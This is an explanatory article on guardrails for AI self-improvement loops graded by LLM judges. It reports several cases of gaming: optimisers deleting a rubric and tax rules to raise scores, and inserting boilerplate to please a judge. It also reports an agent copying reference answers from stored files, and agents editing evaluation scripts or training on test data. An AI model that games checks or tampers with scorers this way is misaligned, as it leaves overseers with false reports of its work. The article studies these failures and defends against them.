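# Deterministic guardrails against self-grading in AI self-improvement

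## How a self-improvement loop works when a language model does the grading

A self-improvement loop is a program that repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. Engineers use such loops to tune systems built on large language models, where adding one sentence to the instructions can change behaviour in ways that nobody predicts from reading it. A second language model, called an LLM judge, often does the measuring. It reads the system's answers, or the proposed change itself, and returns a score or a verdict.

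Judges make mistakes, and a loop acts on every verdict it receives. Deterministic guardrails are safeguards, written in ordinary code and configuration, that keep the judge's verdict from being final. The fullest single account of them is Vansh Wahi's September 2026 preprint *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which describes an architecture called PROCTOR.

### One turn of the loop

A company might use a language model to review contracts. The model receives a prompt containing the company's rules, such as a twelve-month limit on initial terms, and then one clause at a time. Its output must state whether the clause breaks a rule and why. The company's lawyers have marked 100 clauses with the right verdict and reason. The loop is meant to improve the prompt.

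Each turn of the loop starts with the harness running the current prompt on all 100 clauses. The harness is the code around a model that runs it, gives it tools, scores it and records the results. A few lines of code can compare each verdict with the lawyers' verdict, but they cannot easily tell whether an explanation in different words gives the same reason, so an LLM judge grades the explanations. Suppose 70 clauses pass. A model then reads the 30 failures to look for a common cause, and finds that the reviewer overlooks automatic renewals, which can stretch a twelve-month contract to three years. The optimiser, the component that proposes changes to raise the score, is usually a language model too. It writes a patch consisting of one new sentence that tells the reviewer to count renewals towards the term.

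The loop requires one decision on whether to try the patch and another, after the trial, on whether to keep it. In the trial, the harness applies the patch and runs the clauses again. It keeps the patch if 74 pass, but restores the old prompt (a rollback) if 66 pass. The next turn starts from whichever prompt was kept.

Real systems run this loop in different ways. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes Google's version, which has five stages: prepare the data, run the system, grade the results, analyse the failures, then apply a fix and rerun to compare with the earlier baseline. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes two optimisers in more detail. GEPA has a strong model reflect on the evidence from earlier runs and rewrite the whole prompt. SkillOpt reads small batches of successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.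 It ranks these by expected usefulness and applies only the top few, within a limit on edits that shrinks as the run goes on.

Not every system tests each patch before writing the next. In *EfficientSkill* (2026), the optimiser proposes edits after every batch of eight tasks. The edits accumulate across batches, and the program accepts them or rolls them back using separate validation data at only four checkpoints in each pass through the training tasks. This requires fewer test runs, but a harmful edit can remain alongside useful ones until the next checkpoint.

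A self-improvement loop needs a rule for when to stop. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, lists a stopping rule among the five parts of a well-formed loop, along with a trigger, a goal, a verification step and a memory. He wants the program to end in a named state such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, so that running out of budget never counts as success. He thinks the check that decides when the work is done is harder to get right than the wording of the instructions, and matters more. He calls a process a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action. The contract reviewer qualifies because each patch is meant to fix the last batch of failures.

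### What the loop can change

The prompt is the simplest thing for a loop to change. Many systems also keep skills, which are files of reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* treats such a file as a trainable parameter outside the model and keeps the model's own weights frozen. A loop can also change more than text. Some projects related to *SkillOpt* rewrite the harness, and *Recursa* (2026) cites one project that optimises harnesses from end to end and another that updates the harness and weights together.

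Wahi compares some of these targets in a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). A change to the weights is nearly impossible to inspect, but a change to a prompt is easy to read. A lawyer at the contract company could review the sentence about renewals in ten seconds, but she could not say how the reviewer would treat the other 99 clauses after it was added. LLM judges both read patches and measure their effects, which are separate jobs. A judge that grades answers at least sees behaviour, while one that grades patches sees only text that another model wrote to win approval.

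### Why a model does the grading

Builders tend to use a better check than a model's judgment when one exists. Macedo ranks verification methods in five levels: a deterministic test, a rule applied to the text, delayed evidence from the field, a model's judgment against a rubric, and a human checkpoint. He then classified by hand the fifty loops in a public catalogue. Half rely mainly on deterministic tests, and eleven (22 per cent) rely mainly on a model judge. However, the catalogue holds loops for coding agents, and software comes with tests that pass or fail. Contract review has no such test for the quality of an explanation.

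The alternative to grading with a model is human grading, which is expensive. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) calls high-quality annotation an increasing bottleneck in machine learning and says this is why many hope to replace costly labels with strong models. It also warns that doing so introduces biases that can distort comparisons, such as a model's preference for its own output. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that every self-improving agent relies on the assumption that a reliable metric already exists, and that many real applications have no such metric. A company without one can either go without automated improvement or use a model's judgment as the metric.

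Most builders who let a language model do the grading separate the grader from the optimiser. Melnyk and Dai insist that whatever proposes a fix must never grade it, since an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric. They also say plainly that their independent graders are still models and do not supply ground truth, and in their system a person approves each fix. They advise engineers to trust the differences between runs more than any single score. Comparing runs helps with errors that affect all versions alike, but it gives much less protection against the error that a loop produces by choosing among many candidates.

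### How a loop changes the effect of a judge's errors

Suppose the optimiser writes 20 patches for the contract prompt, all exactly as good as the prompt they would replace. The judge scores each one out of 100, with a random error that is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each patch's score is right on average, but the loop keeps the patch with the highest score, which is the one whose error raised its score the most. The expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87, so the winning score is on average about 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points too high.

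The winner seems to be a clear improvement, but it is no better than before. If the loop repeats this ten times, regrading the surviving prompt at the start of each turn, its log will show about 93 points of total gains even though the prompt's quality hasn't changed. The inflation per turn grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.8 points with two to about 12.5 with a hundred.

An error of five points is plausible. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that results from the same test with LLM judges varied by as much as 10 to 15 per cent from one day to the next, too much to detect the 5 per cent gain that a typical small change might bring. To reduce the variation, Scale pools three judges that use differently worded versions of the same prompt.

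A judge with random error can still be useful for choosing between patches. TensorZero's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, a software vendor's post, argues that very noisy evaluators can pick reliably between versions of an agent, and the arithmetic of the example partly supports this. If the true quality of the 20 patches varies with a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge is unchanged, the winner appears about 10 points better than the average patch and is really about 1.4 points better. The loop does improve the agent, but the gain it records is about seven times the real one. Grading the winner again on fresh runs would remove the inflation if the new errors are independent of the first ones.

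That proviso fails when the error depends on the text being graded. If the judge overrates a certain turn of phrase, it will do so every time, and regrading will repeat the mistake. Wahi's second paper contains a small, exact model of this case, in which a system can give five answers. The best has a true value of 0.90 and comes up 16 per cent of the time. Two poor answers, with true values of 0.40 and 0.10, together come up only 4 per cent of the time, but the scorer rates both above the best one. Someone who audited this scorer once, on ordinary output, would find little wrong, because the average score is 0.30 and the average true value is 0.31.

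The system then draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true value of the chosen answer rises at first, to 0.68 at eight draws, then falls as the system more often picks the rare, overrated answers. Applying Wahi's formula to a hundred draws gives an average score of 0.95 but an average true value of 0.29, slightly lower than with no selection. With still more draws, the true value falls towards 0.10. The same arithmetic would apply to a loop that chooses among patches. Wahi offers the model as an illustration, not as evidence of how often deployed systems fail this way. The model does show why a judge's good agreement with human graders on a sample of ordinary answers is weak support for using it inside a loop, because the sample contains few of the answers that the loop will end up choosing.

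A loop also carries its errors forward. Each turn starts from the prompt that won the previous one, so later patches build on whatever the judge wrongly let through. These errors can also damage the loop's means of repair. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows this in agents that are supposed to drop bad skills after seeing them fail.

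### Deterministic checks and final authority

A check is deterministic when its outcome depends only on code and configuration, not on a model's judgment. For the contract prompt, one such check might count the examples that a patch adds and reject any patch that adds more than one. Another might apply the patch provisionally and confirm that the program can still parse the reviewer's output. The same patch gets the same result every time, however well the optimiser argues for it. A patch can pass these checks and still produce wrong answers, because a parser will accept a legally absurd answer if it is correctly formatted.

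In a plain loop, the judge's verdict is final by default, so a patch stays if it raises the score. Wahi proposes to demote the judge "from oracle to advisor" with a rule that a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. A model can still reject a patch that has passed every mechanical check. An over-strict check will sometimes reject a good patch, with no appeal. Wahi accepts this because a wrong rejection only requires another attempt, whereas a wrong acceptance puts a bad patch into the prompt.

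The retention test, the rerun after a patch is in place, can use a fixed rule to compare two pass rates. If an LLM judge helped produce those rates, as it did for the explanations in the contract example, they are not deterministic even though the comparison is.

### PROCTOR and the evidence behind it

PROCTOR divides the work between an orchestrator, the only component that holds tools and state, and several language models that can only read and return text. One of these models, the Teacher, grades proposed patches by reading them. Wahi adds five layers of safeguards: sealed test environments, roles with separate powers, mechanical checks that override the Teacher, holdout cases that the optimiser never sees, and canary cases that a system can pass only by cheating.

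The preprint is a field report by a single author, Wahi, who ran prompt-optimisation loops in production for months on legal and commercial documents and on code quality. He recorded eleven kinds of failure in the evaluation. He was pursuing other goals and did not search for failures systematically, and he cautions against inferring from his list how common each one is.

Wahi's numbers come from about fifty iterations on ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by one case at most. That is a small change for the suite of 100, but in the suite of nine, one case is worth 11 points. Every agent and judge ran on two tiers of one proprietary model family, so it is unclear from his data whether the judges' faults are common to LLM judges in general or specific to that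 family.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi measured how well his code-quality judge agreed with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model he had calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. A judge can therefore gain agreement on those 39 by sharing the model's blind spots, and Wahi asks readers to treat the figures as agreement with reference scores, not with people.

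Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, because the systems run on internal infrastructure that Wahi could not release. His appendices specify the checks and the protocol closely enough for another team to build its own version. Such a team would most want to know whether a loop with these guardrails still improves its prompts as much as one without them, but Wahi held back the performance results, including a comparison with a control optimiser, for a companion paper. His second paper contains a formal framework and the five-answer model but no new experiments with language models, so it is not that companion. PROCTOR's evidence so far can show that a certain failure happened in a working system and that a certain check caught it, but it is too thin to give rates for either.

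## What happens when the optimiser follows the judge's errors

Wahi sorts the failures he recorded into four classes, according to where the score went wrong: in the judge's opinion, in the code and metrics around the judge, in the reference answers, or in what the optimiser did to get a high score. He counts eleven kinds of failure but lists twelve. Most of them would only produce a wrong number in a one-off evaluation, but in a loop they determine which prompt is kept.

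### Four places where a score can fail

LLM judges can overrate work that looks tidy. In one of Wahi's code-quality cases, a backend service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained production credentials and silently discarded every error, describing the error handling as defensive. It had picked out the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

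The same kind of judge can be too harsh. In one case, a contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and also a stray semicolon. The system under test flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, the system and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, but the judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

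Wahi's second class, harness and metric failures, can occur without a judge. In his compliance suites, a program compares the passage the system quotes with the passage a reviewer marked. It divides the number of words the two share by the number that appear in either, and the result must be at least 0.50. If the reviewer marked 40 different words and the system quoted only the 18 that carry the obligation, the result is 18/40 = 0.45, and a good answer fails. The check is deterministic, so it makes the same mistake every time. In another case, a patch changed the output from a single record to a list, which made the scoring program crash on correct answers. Such a crash either halts the run or gives a sound patch a score of zero.

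The third class covers faults in the reference answers, such as a wrong label or a malformed test case that no honest answer could pass. The fourth is reward hacking. In Wahi's runs, for example, some agents read the answers from cached files.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about training a model's weights, instead sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits: surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator's weaknesses, or the surrounding tools and files. Reading cached answers belongs in the last group. A wrong label doesn't clearly fit any of them, because a loop can do harm just by following it. Wahi's classes are more useful for repairing a loop because they identify the part that needs fixing.

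### How bad patches won

In an early prototype, the system that Wahi's loop was improving was itself a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. The loop measured progress by mean absolute error, the average distance between the two.

The optimiser proposed a patch that replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose instead of the labelled fields the harness expected. The harness found no ratings, so its error-handling code silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the empty prompt. Wahi says only a human audit caught it.

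A program that always prints 3 can be more accurate than a real judge because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference scores for four pieces of code are 2, 3, 3 and 4, the program has an average error of 0.5, while a judge that rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5 has an average error of 1. The prototype's judge was less accurate than such a program, and its builders could have discovered this before they optimised anything.

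The next case began with a bug in the program that turned human reviewers' feedback into labels. If a record's metadata lacked a particular string, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement as compliant although mandatory tax clauses were missing. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The loop treated the supposed false alarm as an error to correct, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score but made the system worse at its job.

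A better judge would not have prevented this, because any judge that applied the label faithfully would have marked the correct answer wrong. Code that compared the two labels would have done the same. The bug could mislabel violations as compliant but not the reverse, so an optimiser that follows such labels will tend to remove rules.

In the third case, the optimiser found a weakness on its own. A judge compared the system's explanations with the reviewers' and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate containing those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but according to Wahi, the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

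He gives no figures for the unchanged precision, and the two percentages are hard to reconcile. Among test sets of up to 100 cases, only one with 65 cases could produce both, and none of his suites has 65. The two rates probably come from different numbers of cases, perhaps because the program scored reasoning only where an earlier step had succeeded. The jump is too large to come from rounding, but its exact size means little.

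Wahi describes optimisation as gradient ascent on the evaluator's error. This is a metaphor, since a loop that edits prompts computes no gradient. As in his five-answer model, selection favours whatever the scorer overrates. Wang and colleagues add that effort also matters, because adding a stock phrase is easier than finding more defects. Wahi's cases show that a prompt loop can behave this way, but he also says that nothing goes wrong in an ordinary iteration.

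### Six attempts to repair the judge

The natural remedy is to write better instructions for the judge. Wahi tried this on his code-quality judge over six rounds, running the judge on all 54 directories of code in each round. He reports agreement as a percentage, which can be converted to a whole number of directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches, of 54 | Mean absolute error |
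|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, aimed at leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for backend memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for subscriptions left open in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Until the sixth round, the judge had to give its score before its reasons. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so reasons written after a score tend to justify that score. Reversing the order, with no change to the rubric's wording, produced the best result on both measures. Wahi concludes from this that a model can disregard a rubric but has to follow a fixed output order. He calls the reversal the only reliable gain in the series.

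"Reliable" is too strong for a gain of three directories over the original rubric and five over the previous round, in single runs. The gain is probably more than run-to-run variation, which was typically one case at most, but it is weak evidence that the new order would help on other code. At best, the sixth prompt kept all 25 of the original matches and added three. If the order made no real difference, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time (2 × ½³ = 0.25). For five changes, the figure is about 6 per cent. Both figures assume that the new prompt lost no earlier matches, and any losses would weaken the evidence further.

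Wahi also has no run with both the original rubric and the reversed order. The sixth prompt kept the rubric from round five, so that rubric and the reversed order may have worked together. The reversal is still a sensible choice, since it takes almost no effort and earlier research on LLM judges had recommended it.

His other conclusion, that rewriting the rubric does not work, rests on even smaller differences. Rounds one to five range from 23 to 25 matches, which is about what one would expect if the rewrites had no effect, but is also compatible with a small benefit or harm. Two of the rewrites targeted particular defects. A rule about memory leaks can only change the scores of code that leaks memory, and if two of the 54 directories do, it can add at most two matches. The table shows that one team's edits did not help much on one set of code, which is too little evidence to conclude that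 no change to the instructions could improve the results further.

The judge also did much better on the small subset of directories that Wahi used for tuning. With the same prompt, it reached 80 per cent agreement on the subset but only 51.9 per cent on the full set (the round-six figure). Wahi gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 cases in another. If it was 15, and they belong to the 54 in the full set, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

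Wahi treats the drop as overfitting, meaning that the prompt came to suit the tuning examples rather than code in general. The drop could also come from the labels. The subset of 15 may well be the 15 directories that human engineers, rather than the calibrated model, had scored. In that case, the judge was tested on new code and against a different grader at the same time, and the figures can't separate the two effects. The full set would also include the tuning examples, so 28 of 54 would overstate how well the judge would do on new code.

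### Random errors and one-sided errors

A judge that errs at random will pass some bad work and fail some good work, while a one-sided judge makes mostly one of these mistakes. This difference matters for any loop that has to remove things, such as the skill-retiring agents that Zhang and colleagues studied in *The Blind Curator* (July 2026).

The agent uses at most one skill on each task, and a component called the curator tallies each skill's successes and failures. Once a skill has at least 24 uses, the curator subtracts its failures from its successes and divides by the number of uses. It retires the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower, which means a pass rate of 45 per cent or lower. In general, a margin of τ puts the retirement line at a pass rate of (1 − τ)/2.

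The curator sees only the judge's verdicts. Let p be the skill's true pass rate, f the share of real failures that the judge passes, and g the share of real passes that it fails. The pass rate in the tally will then settle at

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a bad skill has a true pass rate of 20 per cent. If the judge misjudges 20 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, the tally shows 32 per cent and the curator still retires the skill. If the judge instead passes 45 per cent of failures and makes no other mistake, the tally shows 56 per cent and the curator keeps it. More trials would only bring the tally closer to 56 per cent.

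Even a skill that always fails will have a measured pass rate of f. Once f is above (1 − τ)/2, or 45 per cent here, every skill's expected tally lies above the retirement line, and more data won't correct this. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold a cliff.

They also say that retirement still works with random error at any rate below one half, but their formula does not quite support this. A skill that always fails shows a pass rate of f whether or not the judge also fails good work, so errors in both directions also stop retirement at 45 per cent. At 40 per cent, the curator can still retire skills with a true pass rate of up to 25 per cent if the errors run in both directions, but only those below about 8 per cent if the judge makes only false passes. With errors in both directions, it needs about 25 times as many trials as it would with a judge that made no errors.

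The paper also gives a lower bound on how well the whole agent will do:

p₀ − (τ/2 + ε + f)/κ − (1 − κ)/2 − Cδ.

Here p₀ is the expected pass rate with no skills, κ is 1 − f − g, and C is the maximum number of skills in the library. The terms ε and δ allow for chance error in the tallies. With f at 0.45 and g at zero, the subtracted terms add up to more than 1 even if the tallies are perfect, so the bound is negative. A pass rate can't be negative anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing at the cliff.

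To test the argument, the researchers chose a task that code could grade and then falsified the grades. A language model wrote report sections from a fixed set of evidence, and a program checked them against five rules on matters such as citations and unsourced numbers. The researchers used the false grades only in the training rounds and the true grades in the final evaluation. They ran each condition for 12 rounds and repeated it three times.

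On a set of 58 sections that the model sometimes failed, the curator retired about seven skills per run with honest grades. Random errors left that number roughly unchanged, but it had fallen to zero by the time false passes reached 45 per cent. Retirement also almost stopped on programming problems, at 0.3 skills per run, when the team marked 70 per cent of failures as passes. On an easier set of 71 sections, the curator retired only 1.3 skills per run with honest grades and none at 20 per cent false passes, well short of the cliff. The cliff is the point where even the worst skill survives, so retirement can stop at a much lower rate of false passes if the library has no terrible skills.

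The team also tried a real LLM judge, which was extremely strict. It passed only about 1 per cent of bad sections but failed about 95 per cent of good ones, so the curator had almost no means of telling good skills from bad. The curator retired 10.3 skills per run under this judge, which Zhang and colleagues count as retirement being fully active. By their formula, however, even a perfect skill would have a pass rate of only 5 per cent under this judge, so the curator would retire it too.

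Harm to the agent's work is harder to find in the data. On the easier set, 45 per cent false passes lowered the final pass rate by 0.065 compared with honest grades, a difference of fewer than two of the 28 evaluation sections. At 70 per cent, the result was slightly better than with honest grades. A more sensitive comparison on the harder set found no significant difference between libraries grown with honest grades and with 45 per cent false passes (p = 0.61), and no overall benefit from the honest-grade library. The experiment gives good evidence that false passes stop the curator, but little evidence that this makes the reports worse. An operator who watched only the average score could easily miss that retirement had stopped.

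The paper proposes an inexpensive way to test whether working judges come near the cliff, by planting known defects in good work and counting how many the judge passes. *EvoSpatial* (2026), which describes a system that evolves skills and tools for spatial reasoning, gives comparable figures for one judge. The judge accepted 8 per cent of unsupported cases, agreed with human judgments 85.3 per cent of the time and repeated its own verdict 91.3 per cent of the time. If 8 per cent is a fair estimate of its false-pass rate, the judge is far below 45 per cent. But a single audit can't show that the rate will stay there. Zhang and colleagues kept their injected errors independent of what the skills contained, and they warn that a library could acquire phrasing that stops the judge from detecting errors. Wahi's boilerplate patch made a very similar change to a prompt.

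### Convincing changes that made things worse

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when a judge must predict an effect it cannot see. An agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy to win more sign-ups. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: a clear call to action, page size, number of steps and text length. The researchers put the simulator on a separate network so the agent could not reach it.

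The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject by default. The third kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each method ran three times, for six cycles per run.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. The self-report arrangement accepted all 18 of its changes, of which 56 per cent brought no gain. The stronger judge accepted nine of 18, and four of those nine (44 per cent) reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements (37.5 per cent). Its choices were a little better than accepting everything, but picking nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the eight improvements about a third of the time.

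One of the self-report runs shows how the losses happened. The site started with 33 sign-ups. The agent removed two steps from the process, rewrote the headline with a clear call to action, and then removed a verification step, which raised sign-ups to 47, 95 and 104 in turn. Next it added customer endorsements, an email box and a named testimonial. These are ordinary marketing advice, but each one lowered the count, and the site finished at 91. Once the agent had used up the changes that were both plausible and effective, it still had plenty of plausible ideas, but it couldn't tell the good ones from the bad using its own report.

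On average, the self-report runs peaked at 95 sign-ups and ended at 76.7, and the runs with the judge peaked at 100 and ended at 86.7. The measured arrangement ended at 113. It keeps only changes that raise the count, so the count can't fall and there are no false acceptances by definition. A version that told the agent whether it had accepted the change, but not the numbers, ended at a similar 110. This suggests that most of the gain came from the decision rule and little from the extra information.

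Park and Choi included a control in which the files contained everything needed for a correct verdict. The site had to meet five visible requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of copy. The same judge made no false acceptances, while half of the changes accepted under self-report still brought no gain. Park and Choi conclude that the judge's problem was missing information rather than poor quality.

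*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers the rival explanation that a judge without a reference answer can evaluate only what it could solve itself. The sign-up experiment fits both explanations. The judge had no data on how the simulated users would respond, so it could not have worked out the best page either. The experiment also tested only one judge, and a better one might have guessed more accurately.

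The study is a pilot with one agent model and one simulator, and the size of the effect depends on the weights given to the four features. The main definition also changed after the plan was drafted. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that measure all three arrangements would have scored zero, because every unproductive change that the first two accepted on the sign-up task did damage. Counting harmful changes as well is the sensible choice, and the paper reports both versions.

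One of the three improvements that the judge wrongly rejected was the removal of an email verification step, which led to seven more sign-ups in the simulator. The judge's stated reason was that the change would only inflate the number of unverified accounts, and the owner of a real website might well have agreed.

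## Running the tests in a sealed environment

A measured result is more trustworthy than a judge's opinion only if the system under test can't interfere with the measurement. Park and Choi kept their sign-up simulator on a separate network from the website. If they had left it in the same folder, the agent could have read the weights of the four features or edited the program to print a larger number.

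A sealed, or hermetic, test environment contains only declared inputs. It must exclude the right answers, the results of earlier runs, a scorer that the system can edit, network access, and anything left over from a previous case, because each of these can reveal an answer or change a score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists public websites and the version history of code among the places where models commonly find answers. Version history is easy to overlook because it comes with the code, and it may contain the finished solution to the problem the agent is supposed to solve.

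### How to build one

For the contract reviewer, the harness would start each case by creating an empty folder and copying in the current prompt, one clause and any reference document the reviewer has in real use. It would then run the reviewer with the network switched off, save the output elsewhere and delete the folder. If the harness left the old prompt's results in the folder, a new prompt might win only because it was tested second.

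The lawyers' verdicts never enter the folder. A separate program compares them with the saved output, and the LLM judge that grades the explanations also runs outside the folder because it needs the lawyers' reasons. For every run, the harness can load a clean copy of the scoring program from a location the reviewer cannot write to. It can also check the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the program changes, against a recorded value.

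Sealing the test environment blocks routes through files and networks, but the reviewer's answer still has to reach the judge. Wahi's boilerplate patch did not depend on any stolen file, so it would have worked just as well in a sealed environment.

### The answer key in the workspace

Wahi began without a sealed environment. His agents could list and open files, and their workspaces contained stored results from earlier evaluations that included the reference answers. In one run, which he reconstructs from its logs, the agent spent eleven steps on ordinary reasoning and found the task ambiguous. Instead of going back to the contract, it listed the files in its working folder and opened the stored results. It found the expected answer for the current case, wrote "We will output this exact string" in its recorded reasoning, and copied the answer.

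Agents that did this scored 47 out of 47 on a suite of commercial contracts. One case could not be passed honestly, so the perfect score showed that they had cheated. After Wahi removed the file tools and deleted the stored results, the agent passed 32 cases with the same instructions. He made the same comparison on five other suites. The last column of the table converts his percentages into cases.

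| Suite | Cases | With file tools and stored results | With neither | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% | 15 |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% | 11 |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% | 5 |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% | 3 |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% | 4 |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% | 1 |

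A leak like this does more damage in a loop than in a single evaluation. A loop that starts at 47 out of 47 has no failures to study, so it would leave the prompt unchanged. If the score started lower, a patch that encouraged the agent to look around its folder could raise the score and be kept.

Perfect scores on all six suites are strong evidence that the agents copied answers. It is harder to tell how many passes came from copying. Wahi describes the lower figure for commercial contracts as the agent's true capability, but he changed two things between the runs. Removing the file tools would have stopped the copying by itself, even if the stored answers were still there, and it may also have stopped some honest work. At least one of the prompts told the agent to read a reference file before it did anything else, and an agent without file tools had to do the task without that file.

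Copying must explain at least one of the 15 passes lost on the commercial contracts, the one on the impossible case. Copying, lost ability or both could explain the other 14. The 11 passes lost in the scope suite are far too many for normal variation between runs, but the lack of a reference document could have caused some of them. The single pass lost in the policy suite could be normal variation.

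A further test would separate the two effects by giving the same agents their file tools and reference documents in a workspace without stored results. If they scored close to the clean figures, copying would account for nearly all of the gap.

### Agents that stalled without their tools

Removing the tools also caused a new kind of failure. In four cases the agent kept trying to open files it could no longer access until it timed out. A timeout counts the same as a wrong answer in the pass rate. Four timeouts would lower the score of a 17-case suite by 24 percentage points, so any stalls in the clean runs would have widened the gap in the table even without cheating.

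The optimiser first added a plainly worded instruction, at the end of the prompt's section on resources, not to call file tools when they were unavailable. Two of the four cases then finished, but the other two still timed out. The section opened with an emphatic order to read a reference file before proceeding, and Wahi believes the agent began to obey this order before it took the later exception into account. The optimiser then moved the exception to the top of the section and added that it overrode any other instruction to retrieve files. After this second repair, all four cases passed.

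Wahi concludes that the position of a rule matters about as much as its content. However, this rests on two cases, because the first repair had already fixed the other two. The second repair moved the rule, but it also told the agent not to retry and to analyse the text it had been given. Either addition could have ended the loop of failed calls.

The repair does show that the agent could pass those four cases and that the first sealed test had underrated it. A sealed test can underrate a system whenever it removes something the system has in real use. If the contract reviewer normally consults the company's rulebook, the rulebook should be a declared input. Otherwise, the loop will tune the prompt for a reviewer that has no rulebook, unlike the one in real use.

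### Two routes to a false score

Wahi's agents read the answers, but he does not report that they altered the scorer. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested both behaviors separately in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents had to improve small machine-learning models on three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying images, and deciding whether sentences expressed positive or negative sentiment.

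At the start of each episode, a program copied a task, including its training script, evaluation script and data, into a fresh workspace. The agent proposed edits, and the program applied them, trained the model and evaluated it. The agent could get a false score by editing the evaluation script to report a better number, or by editing the training script to train the model on the test data.

Atinafu and Cohen compared four arrangements. The first had no protection. The second locked the scorer by taking the official score from an untouched copy of the evaluation script outside the workspace, though the agent could still edit the copy inside. The third blocked the training script from opening test data but let the edited evaluation script report the score. The fourth combined both protections.

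They labelled an episode as compromised only if they had direct evidence, such as a changed hash or a logged attempt to open test data. A mismatch between the reported score and the trusted one was not enough. To check for false alarms, they ran a control agent that made no edits, for 120 episodes per arrangement with each of two language models, and found none. The unprotected control runs had 11 mismatches in 240 episodes, which they tentatively attribute to noise in the benchmark. Noise does not fully explain the mismatches, because there were none in the 240 control episodes where only the test data was blocked, even though the evaluation script reported its own score there too.

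A scripted attacker then tried both routes in every episode. The team also ran "natural agents", which had the same freedom to edit files. Their prompt asked for a better metric but did not mention cheating.

| Protection | Scripted attack through the scorer | Scripted attack through test data | Natural episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
| Scorer locked | Fails | Succeeds | 0% |
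| Test data blocked | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Both | Fails | Fails | 0% |

For each combination of model and arrangement, the scripted results were the same in all 120 episodes. They confirm that the protections worked as designed and that neither can replace the other. A builder who locks the contract reviewer's scorer but leaves the lawyers' verdicts in the folder can still get a false score of 100 out of 100. With both protections in place, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of successful attacks runs from 0 to 3 per cent. That interval covers only repeats of the same scripts, so it gives no bound for attacks that the researchers did not write.

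The test data was also not fully sealed off. The test files stayed in the workspace, and code inside the running program blocked attempts to open them during training. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logging can miss files the agent reads by starting another program, and a block built into the same code would probably miss them too. A harness that keeps the answers outside the workspace doesn't need to detect every way of opening a file.

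### How often ordinary agents tampered

The natural agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of their episodes. Atinafu and Cohen used two types of natural agent, with equal numbers of episodes for each, and got a rate of 0.5 with both language models. If each episode were an independent coin toss, the chance of attempts in exactly 120 of 240 episodes would be about one in twenty, and the same result in several groups would be very unlikely. Rounding may hide small differences, but the most likely explanation is that one type of agent edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did.

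If so, the 50 per cent depends on the mix of agents the researchers chose. If they had tested three types and one had tampered, they would have reported 33 per cent. The result shows that an ordinary request for a better score can lead to tampering, but not how often agents in general would tamper.

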